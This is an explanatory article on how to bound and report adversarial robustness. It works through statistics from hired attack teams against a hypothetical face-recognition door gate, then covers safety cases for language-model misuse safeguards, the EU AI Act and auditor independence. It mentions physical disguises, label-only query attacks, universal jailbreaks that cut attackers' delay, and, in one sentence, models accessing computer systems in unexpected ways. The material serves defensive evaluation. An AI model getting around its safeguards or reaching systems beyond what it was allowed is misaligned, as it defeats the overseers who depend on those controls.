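An attacker doesn't draw inputs from *D*. Suppose spectacle frames printed with a certain pattern open the gate for anyone who wears them. None of the 30,000 ordinary test subjects would be wearing those frames, so the trials would find no failures and the bound would be correct. An attacker who wore them would still get in every time. A mathematical certificate does cover inputs that an attacker chooses, but only if the changes to the image are far smaller than those made by a pair of spectacles.

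The company could instead treat each attacking team as one sample. If ten independent teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. To get this bound below 5%, 59 teams would all have to fail, and the result would still apply only to attackers much like the hired ones.

The guard stopped all 20 people with fake faces, which gives an upper bound of 14% on the guard's failure rate. If the gate and the guard fail independently, an attacker's chance of getting past both is at most 26% × 14%, or about 3.6%, which is within the company's limit. But if the same masks fool both, the chance could be as high as 14%. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support the second row of the table. The company could test the gate and guard together with many more teams, but it would probably be cheaper to require a PIN as well, since a mask doesn't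 help an attacker guess it.

### Attack results and safety standards

A 2023 study in *Artificial Intelligence Review* compared attack results with the failure rates allowed in safety-critical machinery. For failures that could kill someone, the study used a limit of 10⁻⁹ per second, or one failure in about 32 years. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that rate through ordinary testing would take about 95 years of operation without a failure.

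The study proposed attacks as a quicker test. It applied a range of attacks to image classifiers with various defences, using 100 images each time, and measured

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{misclassified images}}{\text{processing time in seconds}}$$

Under attack, λ was roughly 0.1 per second for handwritten digits and 100 per second for CIFAR-10. These rates are 10⁸ and 10¹¹ times the limit. The study concluded that every configuration fell far short of safety-critical standards.

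The comparison is seriously flawed because safety standards limit how often a system fails in operation, while λ depends on how fast a computer processes a batch of attacked images. Doubling the computer's speed would double λ without making anyone less safe. The study acknowledges that faster hardware raises the failure rate, but treats this as evidence that the problem lies in the model.

A better conversion needs an estimate of how often attacks happen. If an attack works 80% of the time and someone tries it once a year, the system fails about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per second, which is still 25 times the limit. The study's conclusion that these classifiers are unfit for such uses on their own may therefore well be correct, but how far they exceed the limit depends on the attackers as well as the model.

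### Wording the claim

"The gate is robust to adversarial attack" is too vague to test. The company could report this instead:

In November 2026, version 4.1 of the model, with the current camera and settings, refused all ten hired teams entry to the laboratory. Each team had a working staff card, photographs of its owner, $5,000 and one week to prepare. The teams could see whether the door opened but not the model's scores or weights. A card stopped working after three refusals.

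What a reader may infer depends on every detail. Without the rule about three refusals, an attacker could send the many queries that a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump needs. If the gate displayed a match score, the attacker could use it to improve a disguise step by step. Someone who bought the same product could practise at home, where no card ever stops working, so the ten failures would be much weaker evidence that the gate would stop that person.

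The statement is also limited to what happened. The 26% bound is inferred from that result, and the company should report the two separately so that readers can reject the inference and still use the result. A similar statement about a chatbot would need to include the number of attempts per request and the method of judging success, because either can change the measured rate severalfold.

### When a change forces a retest

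The company needs to test again when any part of that statement stops being true. The supplier may update the model, a technician may replace the camera, or managers may decide to leave the door unguarded at night. Attackers may also gain more access, for example if the model's weights leak or the product goes on general sale.

Some changes invalidate only part of the evidence. Removing the guard doesn't affect the results of the 30,000 photograph trials, but it takes away half the support for the claim about prepared impostors. After a model update, the company can rerun the stored photographs in an afternoon. It can also retry the old disguises, but those weren't adapted to the new model, so it needs fresh attempts to fool that model too.

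Evidence can go out of date even if the operator changes nothing. The AI Security Institute counts the discovery of new ways around safeguards as an outside development that matters for testing. It also describes how a team responding to a jailbreak on social media could use an existing safety case. The team would check whether the case already covers that kind of jailbreak, then decide whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

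### Safety cases for language-model safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to give dangerous help. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has this skill but argues that safeguards keep attackers from using it, so the case depends heavily on red-team results.

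In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a control case for a hypothetical assistant. The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm above a threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the aim is to connect measurements of safeguards to decisions about release. The developer would proceed as follows:

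1. Experts write harmful requests that represent a particular route to causing large-scale harm.
2. Red-team members try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long each success takes.
3. A separate team works out how much time an attacker would lose by having accounts banned.
4. The developer puts the total delay into a model of risk.

The risk model estimates annual damage as

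$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f<sub>T</sub>* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day would finish *r* requests in *r/Q* days without safeguards, but needs an extra *E(r)* days to get around them:

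$$p_{\text{with}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{without}}(r/Q)$$

Suppose a project needs 300 answers at ten a day, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days, so the project takes 90 days instead of 30. If 20% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 2% for 90, the safeguards prevent 90% of the successes. A universal jailbreak that takes one day to learn would cut the project to 31 days and bring back nearly all the risk.

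Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep paying people to look for jailbreaks after release, and correct the system within a month if the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, a problem they leave open.

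The case's main strength is that its assumptions are easy to find, but many of them have little support. It offers only "expert assessment" as evidence that the requests are representative and that the risk model errs on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues themselves call the risk model a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a broader objection from safety engineering. They argue that AI developers tend to call a system safe because they could find nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft are safe mainly because engineers reduced the hazards at every stage of design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence for their safety. A safety case written after the important decisions can become "paper safety", a document that just approves them. The example case covers the period after release but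 contains little about how the developer trained the model.

OpenAI has started to apply the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's protections at each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the models, and added safeguards against misuse when the public does. Unlike the hypothetical example, neither document is a completed case that an outsider could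 check claim by claim.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing, but providers would find it hard to show that these measures work without doing any. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they choose beforehand. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the laboratory gate, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

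Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but doesn't specify how many attacks may succeed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses such models under EU and Californian rules.

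| Measure | Status | Requires adversarial testing? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most listed uses to as late as December 2027 | Not by name | None; the provider chooses thresholds |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since 2 August 2025, with Commission fines possible from August 2026 | Yes | None |
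| ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks | Voluntary; an overview (2021) and a part on formal methods (2023) | No; it describes ways to assess robustness | None |
| UK roadmap for third-party AI assurance | Government plan, September 2025 | No | None |
| US accord with six AI companies | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Not in the published commitments | None published |

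The US commitments come from a meeting on 3 December 2026 between the White House and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a different problem from resisting an outside attacker. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

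A company could therefore comply with any of these measures and still have a system that attackers often beat. A single pass mark for all uses would make little sense, because a failure rate that is tolerable in software that sorts a photo album would be disastrous in a system that controls a laboratory door. Someone has to set a limit on failures for each use, and at present that is usually the company that wants to deploy the system.

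### Who does the testing

The company has an interest in the result, so the value of its testers' evidence depends on their independence, access and skill. Clymer and colleagues include an explicit claim about these qualities in their safety case. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for successes and gives them no shares in the company. The testers also get at least as much information and money as the attackers they represent.

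In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and rules for publication. This could give assessors far better access than a public bounty, although OpenAI still decides whom to admit. The US accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

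To improve the supply of assessors, the UK roadmap proposes a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need and guidance on what information companies should give them, with professional certification as a later step. OpenAI has backed two California bills, AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors and SB 813 on independent safety assessments.

Before the ten teams attack the laboratory gate, the company can partly check their ability by giving each of them an older gate with a known weakness. If four teams fail to beat the old gate, their failure against the new one is very weak evidence that the new gate is secure. Counting only the other six raises the upper bound on the share of capable teams that would succeed from 26% to 39%.
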